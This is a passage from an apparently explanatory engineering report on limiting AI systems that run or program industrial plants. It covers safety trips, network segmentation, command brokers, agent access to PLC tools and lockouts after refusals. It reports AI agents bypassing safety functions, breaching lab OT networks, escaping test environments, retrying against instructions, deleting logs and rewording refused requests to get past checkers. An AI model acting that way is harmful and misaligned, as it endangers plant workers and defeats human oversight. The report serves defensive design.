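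Lundteigen explains that the standards require other measures to compensate while a safety function is out of service, and that someone has to monitor those measures. On the reactor, a bypass could automatically put the AI in its advisory role and hold the setpoint at 150 °C. The bypass should also expire automatically and stay visible on the operator's screen until it does. The AI must not be able to set a bypass itself, because an agent asked to prevent unnecessary trips might do so by bypassing the safety function.

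The trip needs its own thermometer for the same reason as the supervisor does. If the AI and the SIS shared one that read 20 °C too low, the AI could overheat the reactor and the trip would not act until a true 200 °C. If only one demand in 20 arose in this way, the trip would fail on about

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.055

of its demands, eleven times as often as with its own thermometer.

Even if the AI cannot write to the safety instrumented system (SIS), the two can still depend on the same sensor. This happens if the AI receives a read-only copy of the SIS's temperature reading, which many sites would consider harmless, and uses it to choose setpoints. The AI should control the reactor from the ordinary thermometer and use the SIS's reading only for comparison.

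### Hazards that no trip was designed for

A trip protects only against the accidents its designers considered. The reactor's trip stops the feed and opens the coolant valve. If these actions take as long to work as the fallback's, the contents heat up another 10 °C, to a peak of 190 °C. The vessel can presumably withstand that, because the engineers would have checked it when they set the trip at 180 °C.

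They may not have checked the effect of running too cold for a long time. If the vessel holds unreacted material that can release 100,000 kJ and cooling then fails, the temperature can rise by 50 °C after the feed has stopped. The trip would act as designed at 180 °C, but the temperature could still reach 230 °C. The relief valve might also be too small if its designers assumed a slower reaction.

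An AI makes such gaps more likely to matter because it can find ways of running the plant that no operator has tried, as the one at Yokkaichi did. The hazard study for an older plant was probably based on the assumption that people would keep operating it in the usual way. Lundteigen notes that even changing a setpoint in a safety system may require the owner to revise the earlier hazard analysis. The same should apply when an AI can hold the reactor at a new combination of temperature, feed and cooling. If the study has not covered a combination, the AI's limits should exclude it.

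Some harms have no trip to prevent them. An AI that gradually wears out a pump or spoils a food product may never bring any measurement to a trip limit.

### The cost of false trips

A safety trip when nothing is wrong stops production, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. On a grid, a relay that opens a healthy line pushes its current onto other lines and may overload them. Designers therefore have to balance needless trips against failures to trip, usually by using voting logic across several sensors.

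Suppose each thermometer has a hidden dangerous failure 0.01 times a year and gives a false high reading 0.1 times a year. Suppose also that 5% of each kind of fault affects every thermometer at once, and that staff test the thermometers yearly and repair the cause of a false reading within a day. The table leaves out failures of the logic and valves.

| Thermometers and rule | PFD if faults were independent | PFD with 5% shared faults | False trips a year |
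| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Two, and either can trip | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| Three, and any two can trip | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

A second thermometer makes the trip more dependable but doubles the false trips. The two-out-of-three vote reduces both missed trips and false trips. In either case, shared faults account for most of the remaining probability of failure on demand (PFD), so using a different make of thermometer may help more than adding a fourth of the same kind.

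False trips also lead people to weaken the protection. Staff at Buncefield gave priority to two of the incoming pipelines because they believed the depot could face a financial penalty for slowing or stopping them. A manager whose reactor trips five times a year will feel similar pressure and may ask to raise the limit from 180 °C to 185 °C. If the thermometers are causing the trips, a vote among three of them is a better remedy. If the AI is causing the trips, they are not false, and the AI's limits need to change.

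## Separating networks and controlling the path back to the plant

The reactor's trip is independent of the AI only if no network path connects them. The setpoint limits and the fallback controller need similar protection, because an agent that could load a new program into the PLC could remove them. Engineers therefore decide which computers may exchange data, and in which direction, and block all other traffic.

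### Zones, conduits and the buffer network

Under ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, engineers group equipment with the same security needs into zones and connect the zones through controlled paths called conduits. They list what each conduit may carry, and a firewall drops the rest. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), describes this in Food Engineering as allowing only communication the owner has explicitly approved.

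Many sites put a buffer network, also called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the plant and the business network. No connection runs directly between the two. A plant computer copies readings to a server in the buffer, and office computers read them from there. An intruder or a faulty program in the office must then get past another barrier to reach the plant.

The example reactor could have five zones. The safety zone holds the SIS and its engineering computer, and the control zone holds the PLC, the supervisor and the fallback controller. The operations zone holds the operators' screens and the data archive. The fourth zone is the buffer, and the fifth is the AI zone, which might be a server on site or a vendor's cloud.

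| From | To | What may pass | Which AI needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Control | A copy of the SIS temperature, for comparison only | Either |
| Control | Operations | Readings and alarms | Either |
| Operations | Control | Operators' settings | Either |
| Operations | Buffer | Copies of selected readings | Either |
| Buffer | AI | The same copies | Either |
| AI | Buffer | Requests to change three values | Closed-loop only |
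| Buffer | Control | Requests that have passed a check | Closed-loop only |

Five zones could exchange data in 5 × 4 = 20 directions. The table permits seven of them for a closed-loop AI and five for an advisory one. It allows no data into the safety zone in either case, so staff have to change the trip's settings from inside that zone.

A firewall mostly checks where traffic comes from, where it is going and what type it is. Some industrial firewalls also inspect the command inside each message, and can let a program read a value but not write one. Neither check establishes whether a value the program writes is right for the reactor.

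### Sending data out through a one-way gateway

A firewall depends on its settings, and one mistaken rule can open a path in both directions. A hardware one-way gateway, or data diode, typically joins two networks with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so no change of settings can make it send data back to the plant.

The drawback is that the plant never learns whether a message arrived. Suppose the reactor sends a reading every minute, or 525,600 a year, and one in 1,000 fails to arrive. The AI then misses about 526 readings a year. If the plant sends every reading twice and the losses are independent, the AI misses only

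525,600 × 0.001² ≈ 0.5

readings a year. Losses often come in bursts, though, so the plant should leave a gap between the two copies. Each reading also needs a time and a serial number. Without them, the AI could not distinguish a steady 150 °C from a gateway that stopped working an hour ago.

A one-way flow suits an advisory AI, which needs readings from the plant but gives its output to a person. The operator can read the advice on a separate screen that belongs to the AI zone. An engineer also can't use a script to copy the AI's recommended setpoint into the controller, because the gateway provides no path back to it.

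CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, or pass it through an intermediary, without giving the AI persistent inbound access that attackers could use to reach the plant. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and staging buffers that the owner audits. In their predictive maintenance example, the model sits in a separate data zone and has read-only access.

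The gateway does not protect the data that leaves. The agencies warn that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information have lasting value to attackers, and that a model trained on measurements may retain those measurements for longer than the owner expects. They suggest sending only the features or summaries the AI needs. The plant could send the reactor's temperature, feed rate and coolant flow but keep the PLC's program and the trip settings inside.

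### Outward connections that let commands in

Data can flow both ways over a network connection, whichever side opens it. Many firewalls block every connection that starts outside the plant but allow plant computers to open connections to the internet. When a plant computer contacts a vendor's cloud service, the reply comes back over the same connection and could contain a new setpoint. The owner can therefore truthfully say that the plant accepts no inbound connections even when a cloud service is controlling its reactor.

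In a 2026 SANS Institute survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Among AI deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could do so. A typical system combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands, which may help to explain why some owners don't know what their AI can do.

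The figures are better evidence of write access in working plants than product announcements are, though they depend on what respondents knew about their own systems, and the SANS Institute arranged to present them jointly with OPSWAT, a security vendor. An owner who is unsure should assume that the AI has write access until someone has tested it.

### Three designs for the return path

A closed-loop AI needs to send values back to the plant, so a single one-way gateway is not enough. The agencies prefer pushing data outward, but that leaves open how a command should return. Engineers can choose among three designs or combine them.

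| Design | What checks the value | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person re-enters it | The operator | Slow; typing errors; copying without thought |
| A broker accepts listed commands | Software in the buffer network | Usually checks the command without knowing the state of the plant |
| The plant side verifies each request | Software in the control zone, using live readings | More to build and maintain; depends on the plant's sensors |

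Having operators retype the AI's recommendations into the controller keeps the one-way gateway intact, but it works only for occasional changes. An AI that recommends three values every five minutes produces 432 numbers in a 12-hour shift. If the operator mistypes one in 1,000, a wrong number enters the controller about every 2.3 shifts, even when the AI is right. Range limits in the controller would catch some of these errors, but not a setpoint of 154 °C typed in place of 145 °C.

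A broker is a program that receives requests, compares them with a list of permitted commands and passes on only those that match. The plant can collect the approved requests from the broker at regular intervals, so that nothing outside has to open a connection to the control zone. For the reactor, the list might contain only these:

- a temperature setpoint from 140 to 155 °C, in steps of 0.5 °C;
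- a feed rate from 0 to 110% of normal, in steps of 1%;
- a coolant ceiling from 90 to 100%, in steps of 1%.

These give 31, 111 and 11 possible values, so the AI can send only

31 × 111 × 11 = 37,851

different combinations. If a simulation of each takes ten seconds, one computer can test them all from a given starting state in less than five days. No such test is possible for a remote-desktop connection, through which an AI could change anything on the screen. A short list therefore makes the worst-case tracing from earlier much easier, although the assessor still has to choose the starting states and consider sequences of commands.

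The broker's fixed minimum of 90% on the coolant ceiling has to suit the worst conditions, but a check inside the plant could allow more. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has developed a design with such a check, called NAMUR Open Architecture. It leaves the existing control system largely unchanged and adds a separate channel that carries data out for monitoring and optimisation. To propose a change, a system on the outer side has to send a request, and a plant-side function called verification of request has to accept it before anything happens.

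Suppose the reactor's verification rule requires enough cooling capacity to remove 20% more heat than the reaction produces. With the earlier heat figures, a reactor at 150 °C and normal feed produces 100 units, so it needs a coolant ceiling that allows 120, which is 60% of full flow. At 155 °C it produces 141 units and needs a ceiling of 85%. The plant side could therefore accept a ceiling of 70% at 150 °C and refuse the same request at 155 °C.

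The plant side has to check the request on arrival and again as conditions change, because with a ceiling of 60%, the reaction produces more heat than the coolant can remove once the contents pass about 152.6 °C. When the margin shrinks, the plant side has to raise the ceiling by itself. The supervisor from the earlier section does the same work, so engineers may as well build the two together.

Requests can also go out of date before they arrive. Each one should carry an expiry time and the readings it was based on. If the AI calculated a ceiling based on a reactor temperature of 150 °C and the plant now measures 156 °C, the plant side can refuse the request without knowing why the two differ. A broker without live readings can enforce the expiry time but cannot make this comparison.

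For the reactor, it would be sensible to combine a broker that uses the short list with a verification rule in the control zone. The list keeps unexpected kinds of command out of the plant, and the rule checks the remaining commands against the plant's current state. Re-entry would suit rare changes, such as a new permitted range after maintenance.

### Tests with attacking AI models

In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from a test of how well such barriers hold against AI models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory. It contained hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the network boundaries but no engineering documents.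 The models needed human approval before any physical action.

The models met their objectives in all eight scenarios. In one run, they took a little more than 16 minutes to go from first breaching the outer network to acting among the controllers. According to Infocom, firewalls, segmentation (the division of a network into zones) and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one test.

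Local mode is set on the equipment and does not depend on the network. A drive in local mode commonly accepts a start command only from its own panel, no matter who sends a remote command or how valid it looks. Engineers could leave the reactor's feed pump in local mode after every trip, so that a person has to go to the pump before feeding resumes. They should not do the same with a standby coolant pump, because local mode also blocks correct remote commands, and the control system may need to start that pump within seconds.

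In the laboratory, a single trusted SCADA gateway held authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every PLC the models had identified. An assessor should therefore count how many devices each permitted connection can command. A company that runs twenty reactors could give each reactor its own broker, so that a fault in one broker's list affects only that reactor.

Booz Allen recommends stricter segmentation, less remote access, stronger security for supervisory software, and no default or reused passwords. It also advises owners to monitor controllers for changes, because the models were harder to notice when they used ordinary industrial protocols and trusted connections. It recommends that owners keep tested backups of control logic and settings, and practice restoring them.

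The 16-minute run leaves little time for someone to read an alert, phone a manager and decide whether to disconnect the plant. Owners can make that decision in advance by naming the alerts that justify cutting the link and giving the shift operator permission to cut it. Once the link is cut, the controllers need preset values to run on, as they do when the AI stops responding.

These were deliberate attacks in a laboratory, and a real plant's equipment and mechanical safeguards could produce different results. Unlike the attackers, an AI that miscalculates a setpoint does not try to get around a firewall, but an agent with a task to finish may try another route when the usual one is blocked. Segmentation still seems worthwhile on this evidence, mainly because it gains time and makes unusual activity easier to see. The SANS Institute, which sells training in industrial security, describes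 intrusions at sites with defensible architecture as "slower, louder, and easier to manage".

### Does the standard leave little risk?

Reynolds is more confident. He says a site that follows ISA/IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI", because the network will block any communication outside the zone unless the owner has allowed it. This is a good answer to one common worry, that an AI feature in a new controller will contact its vendor without the owner's knowledge. The feature will fail to connect, and the owner will find out.

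His argument is weaker where the product needs the connection. The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may require internet access. The owner of such a device has to open a conduit to the vendor's cloud or do without the feature. The zone rules then permit the traffic, and the consequences of an AI error depend on what the conduit can carry. This seems to be the usual arrangement, since most of the deployments with write access in the SANS figures used the cloud.

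Cloud dependence is partly a choice. Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions, which sells software for operators' screens, told Food Engineering to expect AI for on-site use, including fully self-contained language models. An owner who buys one can keep the control zone closed and rely on Reynolds's argument for communication with the outside. But a model inside the zone can send a wrong value to a nearby valve without crossing any boundary.

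The standards grade security by the kind of violation it has to withstand, from casual or accidental violations at level 1 to attacks backed by extensive resources at level 4. An owner could reasonably choose level 1 for a predictive model with one output, on the grounds that it can only make mistakes. That choice is less reasonable for an agent that can search for other routes, since the models in Booz Allen's tests often changed their methods after a failure.

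Vendors' remote access needs separate treatment because it often reaches the computers that program the controllers. The agencies want new connections to go through the site's existing buffer network or jump host, a guarded computer that outside users must log in to first. Opening the connection only for scheduled work also helps. A connection used two hours a month is open about 0.3% of the time, but a mistaken change made during those hours can do as much damage as one made over a permanent link.

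Staff also have to verify who is requesting access. Site personnel often approve after-hours remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice. Help Net Security reports that one in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff. Calling the vendor back on a known number is a simple precaution.

US agencies have moved towards zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder may already be in the network and so checks every request rather than trusting whatever is inside a zone. CISA and several federal departments published guidance on applying it to OT in April 2026, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has since issued its own, according to ExecutiveGov. The NSA's guidance is mainly for national security systems and defence networks, but civilian plants can use the same principles. Owners looking for newer US documents may need to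 search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to replace the first term with the second.

Zero trust would stop an unknown program from writing the reactor's setpoint. It offers much less protection against an approved AI that writes the wrong value, because verifying the sender's identity doesn't check whether the value is correct.

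### Checking that the separation exists

A plant should test whether its networks are isolated instead of relying on a network diagram, which shows only the intended design. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and compromised several companies' systems, as Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy recounts in POWER.

For the reactor, the engineers could try to reach every other zone from the AI's server, using each kind of traffic the server can produce. Any successful connection should match a row in the table of conduits. They should run these tests on a copy of the network or during a shutdown, because unexpected traffic can disrupt old controllers.

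A second test is to disconnect the AI zone and watch what changes in the plant. If an advisory system has no return path, the reactor should keep running exactly as before. If a setpoint or pump schedule stops updating, the list is missing a connection. The test also shows whether the plant can run without the vendor's cloud, which the owner needs to know before an outage.

Neither test finds every path. A support technician may have fitted a mobile-network modem that connects only when needed, and staff carry files past the barriers by hand. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as a way into their networks, up from 15% a year earlier. This category includes engineering laptops and the USB drives that carry patches and project files into isolated plants. Over the same year, securing these devices fell from fourth to seventh among respondents' budget priorities.

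An AI error can take the same route. If an engineer copies a program written by a language model onto a USB drive and loads it into the PLC, the program will run even though the one-way gateway is working correctly. The site should check files carried in by hand as strictly as those that arrive over the network. It should also repeat all these tests after a new product is installed, a vendor visits or a firewall changes.

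### Wrong commands on a permitted path

Suppose the reactor's ordinary thermometer reads 20 °C too low, and the AI requests a setpoint of 155 °C, a feed rate of 110% and a coolant ceiling of 90%. The request comes from the right server, through the right conduit, in the right format, and every value is on the broker's list, so each barrier passes it. The verification rule may pass it too, because it uses the same thermometer and so calculates the reactor's heat from a temperature that is too low.

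The reactor's true temperature is now heading for 175 °C, so protection depends on the supervisor's second thermometer and, if that fails, on the trip. A more expensive gateway would not help, because the network is working as designed. Restricting what the conduit accepts reduces the harm an error can cause, but a conduit that accepts enough to be useful will always let some wrong values through.

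Conduits that carry three numbers are easier to restrict than the path engineers need for loading new programs into controllers. A new program can change the limits, the list and the verification rule together.

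## Restricting what AI agents can change in engineering tools

The example reactor's 155 °C setpoint limit is a line in a PLC program. Engineers write these programs in engineering tools, the software that programs controllers and stores their settings. An AI agent with full access to an engineering tool can raise the limit to 170 °C and then write a setpoint of 165 °C, which the controller will accept.

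### Edits that weaken the safeguards

The same access could weaken most of the reactor's other safeguards.

| What the agent edits | Example on the reactor | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller code | The setpoint limit goes from 155 to 170 °C | The AI can request temperatures at which the reaction produces more heat than full cooling removes |
| Alarm settings | The alarm goes from 165 to 175 °C | The operator has 100 seconds before the trip instead of 5 minutes |
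| Trip value | The trip goes from 180 to 200 °C | The contents can peak at about 210 °C instead of 190 °C |
| Bypass list | The trip stays on the list after a repair | The reactor has no trip until someone notices |
| Maintenance plan | The trip test moves from every year to every three years | The trip's PFD rises from 0.005 to 0.015 |

When the agent makes one of these edits, no valve moves and the temperature stays at 150 °C, so the supervisor has nothing to react to and the operator sees nothing unusual. Unlike a wrong setpoint, which lasts only until the AI writes the next one, a wrong limit stays in the program until someone finds it. The harm appears only when something else fails, perhaps months later.

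Changing the test interval in the maintenance plan requires no access to the safety instrumented system. Tripling the interval triples the trip's probability of failure on demand, which lowers the trip from safety integrity level 2 to level 1. An agent told to cut maintenance hours might well propose this, and the planner might notice only the saving.

### Engineering agents on the market

Several new products connect agents to engineering tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other software. According to All About Industries, an MCP server offers a set of defined tools, and an MCP client passes the model's requests to the server. The server's list of tools therefore determines what an agent can do through that connection.

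CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3* (2026) describes a server that gives cloud or local language models direct access to projects in the company's PLC programming software, where they can generate and correct code from a prompt. *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026), from the automation company Beckhoff, describes the company's assistant, which works with the customer's choice of model.

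Siemens markets its Eigen Engineering Agent as doing the work instead of suggesting it. The agent writes PLC code, creates operator screens and configures devices, according to Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026). Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering* reports that the agent presents its results for human review and approval.

Some tools from smaller developers can also change a running controller. TcKit's *AI-assisted development toolchain for TwinCAT 3 PLC engineering* includes tools that write to a running PLC and restart it. These tools require explicit confirmation by default, and the developers warn that the product is not yet ready for production. TiaCommander, a free beta for Siemens's software, offers 166 actions, including deployment. It can store PLC passwords, and it tries a project's own password first, then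 a global one. If a site uses one password for all its controllers, an agent working on one project may be able to access the others.

A default confirmation prompt is easy to switch off. In TechIndustryX's *Bring AI coding agents into TwinCAT engineering*, the quick-start instructions for one of the two supported coding agents include the command "/allow-all on", which gives the agent blanket approval.

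It is harder to establish how much plants use these products. The Siemens agent went on general sale on 20 April 2026 after a pilot with over 100 customers in 19 countries, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). Siemens also says that more than 100 companies in 19 countries are using it, and names three. The two counts are almost identical, so the second may consist mostly of pilot customers.

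The robot maker KUKA uses an agent called SemaPLC in several internal projects. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for KUKA, report in *SemaPLC* that the agent cut PLC development time by an average of 45%, a figure that comes from the projects' own reports. These accounts are reasonable evidence that engineers now use agents to write control code. They don't show how much of that code runs in plants, or that any plant routinely lets an agent load it without review.

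### How often the generated code is wrong

A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs, a cycle called a scan. A program can compile, meaning the tool can translate it for the controller, and still produce the wrong outputs.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 301 programming tasks. It ran each generated program and a correct reference program on the same inputs, and compared every output after every scan. When the models had one attempt at each task, 84.9% of their programs compiled but only 74.6% matched the reference throughout. For GPT-5.5, the best model, 96.7% compiled and 84.4% matched.

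The models did much worse on longer programs, succeeding on 87% of tasks with a reference program of up to 20 lines but only 49% of those with more than 80. Programs for real plants can be far longer. Newer models may well do better. However, half of the tasks had only one test scenario, so a program that passed could still fail in other conditions.

Chen and colleagues studied 157 programs that compiled but gave wrong outputs. Checking the outputs only at the end of each test would have missed 98 of them, because the outputs had become correct again by then. In one case, a light came on one scan late because the program started a timer before reading the motion sensor. That delay hardly matters for a light, but an output that is wrong for one scan can set a latch that keeps a pump running.

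Tu and colleagues also tested programs inside existing projects, where the code has to use signals and function blocks that other engineers defined. SemaPLC checks its code against the requirement, compiles it, and runs it with test inputs. On 65 such tasks, SemaPLC's average score for matching the reference outputs was 52.2 out of 100 across seven models, and 65.4 with the best model. The score left out alarm and fault outputs, so it gives little information about the code that matters most for safety.

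On 117 smaller tasks, an average of 72.6% of SemaPLC's programs passed a formal check, in which software tries to prove that a program has certain required properties. A program counted as a success if at least 80% of its properties passed. The tasks had about five properties each, so a program could fail one, such as an interlock, and still succeed. In a separate analysis of 32 programs with timers, the software could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties it checked.

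Running the code caught errors that compiling it did not. In a refinery task, the program had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. The first version SemaPLC wrote compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test with low flow exposed the mistake, and the agent corrected it.

### Rules for an engineering agent's access

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Their guidance covers IT, but the advice applies even more strongly to a tool that can reprogram a reactor.

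On a strict reading, this rules out letting an agent load code into the reactor's PLC. Drafting code in a separate copy of the project could still qualify as low-risk if nothing reaches the plant without review. The project files may be sensitive, which is one reason KUKA runs its models on its own computers.

The following rules would keep an agent's work in that category.

| Rule | On the reactor |
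| --- | --- |
| A separate identity for each agent | The agent logs in under its own name and never uses an engineer's account |
| Read-only access by default | It can read programs, alarm settings and test plans; any write access has a stated purpose and an end date |
| A fixed list of typed commands | It can draft a program in the copy, but cannot run scripts or control a remote desktop |
| No write access to limits or safety logic | No command can change setpoint limits, alarm limits, trip values, bypasses or test intervals |
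| Independent review of generated code | An engineer reviews each program and runs tests that the model did not write |
| A physical key switch | The PLC accepts a new program only after a person turns a key at the cabinet |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | The engineering tool records every command on a server where the agent has no write access |

A typed command has fixed fields, and each field accepts only one kind of value. A command for rewording an alarm message might take an alarm number from 1 to 40 and up to 80 characters of text. The agent cannot use it to raise the alarm limit, because the command has no field for the limit. By contrast, a general command such as "run this script" can change anything the agent's account has permission to change.

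The agent's permissions also tend to grow. The agencies describe a procurement agent that receives broad access to finance systems, email and contracts so that it can work without interruption. Nobody reviews its permissions after the first day, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the commands come from a trusted agent.

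The same drift could happen at the reactor without an attacker. Suppose an engineer gives the agent write access during a shutdown so that it can rename 2,000 signals. If nobody withdraws that access, the agent can still edit the program when the reactor restarts. The agencies recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends and checking the agent's permission at every request. They also advise owners to keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to all others. Many owners may not have such a register. According to TechInformed, 82% of enterprises in a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security, had found AI agents they didn't know about.

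The agencies require a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. On the reactor, the list of these actions should include loading any program into the PLC. Keeping the list short protects against approval fatigue. The rule against the agent writing to limits also helps, because engineers never have to judge requests that the agent cannot make.

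Separating the step of proposing a change from the step of applying it also fits the evidence from IT. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

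Having the same model check its own work is not enough for independent review. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for their own programs, without seeing the programs first. In a trial on 24 tasks, 138 of these test suites ran reliably on the correct reference program, but only 75 accepted it. When the researchers planted small errors in reference programs that the tests had accepted, the tests missed about a quarter of the errors.

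The key switch gives no protection while an engineer is making a legitimate update, because an agent on the same computer could then load a different program. The engineer should therefore compare a digital fingerprint of the program in the controller with that of the reviewed version. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. SemaPLC uses a similar comparison to make sure that the code it delivers is the code it compiled. The switch also slows updates, because someone has to travel to the cabinet for each one, which may take hours at a remote pumping station.

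The logs need protection even when the agent has no reason to hide anything. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

### A machine that treats agent and operator alike

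*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used several of these rules on a real machine. An agent wrote programs, called recipes, for a sputtering machine, which deposits thin films in a vacuum chamber. The agent had to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick.

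The agent reached the machine through an MCP server with 17 tools. Twelve were read-only, and four checked, uploaded, started or stopped recipes. The remaining tool could send direct commands to devices, but the agent's key did not permit its use. One of the read-only tools listed the machine's interlocks, but no tool could change them.

The machine's control software enforced these permissions and checked every command again on arrival. The agent's commands followed the same path through the interlocks as commands from the operators' panels. This arrangement is also good for the reactor. If the PLC blocks the feed pump from starting without coolant, it should do so whether a person or an agent sends the command.

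Before the first mirror was made, Penkov and colleagues set a pass mark that required the average thickness of a pair to be within 3% of the target. The first two mirrors were about 20% too thick because carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. The agent received the measurements and corrected its recipe. The next two mirrors were off by 2.26% and 0.79%, and both passed.

The interlocks did not stop the bad mirrors, because they protect the machine and include no rules about the film. They also let the agent run a complete recipe with an empty holder after an operator forgot to load the glass. Several other rules, such as limits on film thickness and on how fast the power could rise, existed only as written instructions for people to apply. Giving agents the same interlocks as operators therefore protects a plant only from the errors those interlocks block, and many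 plants rely on trained operators to prevent the others.

The study also found 16 defects in the machine's software, settings and records. A successful reply meant only that the software had accepted a command. If an interlock then blocked the command, the refusal appeared only in a log. In one run, a power reading failed to update, so the agent could not detect that the chamber had no plasma. The settings file also had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, which a researcher noticed before the agent used the real chamber. An agent connected to a plant should therefore confirm each change with a separate reading, and engineers should check the labels it relies on.

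The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. Nobody deliberately tried to break the permissions, whereas another team ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter for AI-written code and found that part of it could be evaded. The results cover only four mirrors from one machine, and the researchers did not make the planned comparison with a new recipe written by a person. The lead researcher also owns the company that sells the control software.

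### Retries

The sputtering machine once rejected three uploads because an operator had left it in local mode. The agent had been instructed to stop, but it kept checking whether the machine had returned to remote mode. This did no harm, but repeated attempts are riskier when the check that blocks them is unreliable.

Suppose a checker, such as a second language model or a tired reviewer, misses a fraction m of bad requests. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

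P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 0.1 and n = 10, P is 0.65. A fixed limit gives the same refusal each time.

| Attempts | Checker that misses 1 in 10 | Checker that misses 1 in 100 | Working fixed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 | Over 0.999 | 0.63 | 0 |

A better checker helps less than it seems to, because software can make 100 attempts in minutes. If a checker misses a tenth of the requests it should block and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 0.65. Real attempts are rarely independent. If the checker always misses the same tenth of requests and always catches the others, repeating one request ten times leaves its chance of getting through at 0.10. If the agent uses each refusal to reword its request, the chance could be higher than 0.65.

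The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. This check may catch some mistakes, but the table gives a reason not to make it the only safeguard for an engineering tool.

Retries have a related effect on generated code. Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and one wrong program in ten, and the agent keeps trying until it accepts one. If the model writes a correct program three times in four, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

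(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 3%

On a hard task that the model gets right only one time in ten, the share rises to 47%. In both cases, the reviewer sees a program that has passed its checks. The tool should therefore report how many attempts the program took, since a high number suggests a hard task and a less trustworthy result.

### Lockout after a refusal

Engineers can prevent repeated attempts by having the engineering tool suspend the agent's write access for a task after the first refusal, until a person has read the refused request. A checker that misses one bad request in ten would then let a bad request through with probability 0.10, compared with 0.65 if the agent could make ten independent attempts.

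The tool has to enforce this itself, because the sputtering agent did not stop when its instructions told it to. The tool should also keep the count per task instead of per session, because some agents can create other agents, and each new one would otherwise start from zero. SemaPLC already keeps its count of repairs when the code changes, so an edit does not give the agent more attempts.

Lockout wastes time when the checker refuses a good request. If an agent makes 20 good requests a day and the checker wrongly refuses one in 20, it locks the agent out once a day on average. Locking the agent out only after a third refusal would make this rarer, but would give the agent three attempts at a bad request and a 0.27 chance of getting it through.

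The tool should distinguish a fault, which the agent may retry, from a refusal for permission or safety reasons. Locking the agent out after every error would be worse, because many errors are ordinary faults. In five runs of the sputtering machine, the first pressure command had no effect, and retrying worked each time.

For the reactor, one refused request to change a limit, an alarm, the trip or a maintenance interval should lock the agent out. The agent has no permission to change these, so asking means that it has misunderstood its task or is looking for a way around a safeguard. Allowing three refusals before a lockout would be reasonable for draft code in the copy, because a bad program still has to pass review.

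The lockout should cover only engineering access, so that it cannot interrupt the controllers that run the reactor. If the plant needs an urgent change during a lockout, an engineer can make it by hand, which is slower and requires someone on site who still knows how. The engineer who lifts the lockout should record why the tool rejected the agent's request, because lifting it without reading the reason just lets the agent try again.

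## Adding up the layers and re-checking them as the AI's role grows

The example reactor now has a reviewer, limits on the AI's commands, a trip and a relief valve, and each will fail occasionally. Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often they will all fail at once. The estimate holds only for the model, staff and permissions the engineers assumed, so they have to revisit it as the AI's role grows.

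### One cause and one consequence

Several chemical companies developed LOPA separately in the 1990s, and it came into general use after a textbook appeared in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, review what users have got wrong since then. Bridges and Dowell were the textbook's principal authors. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, here an unsafe AI proposal and a burst vessel, and calculates

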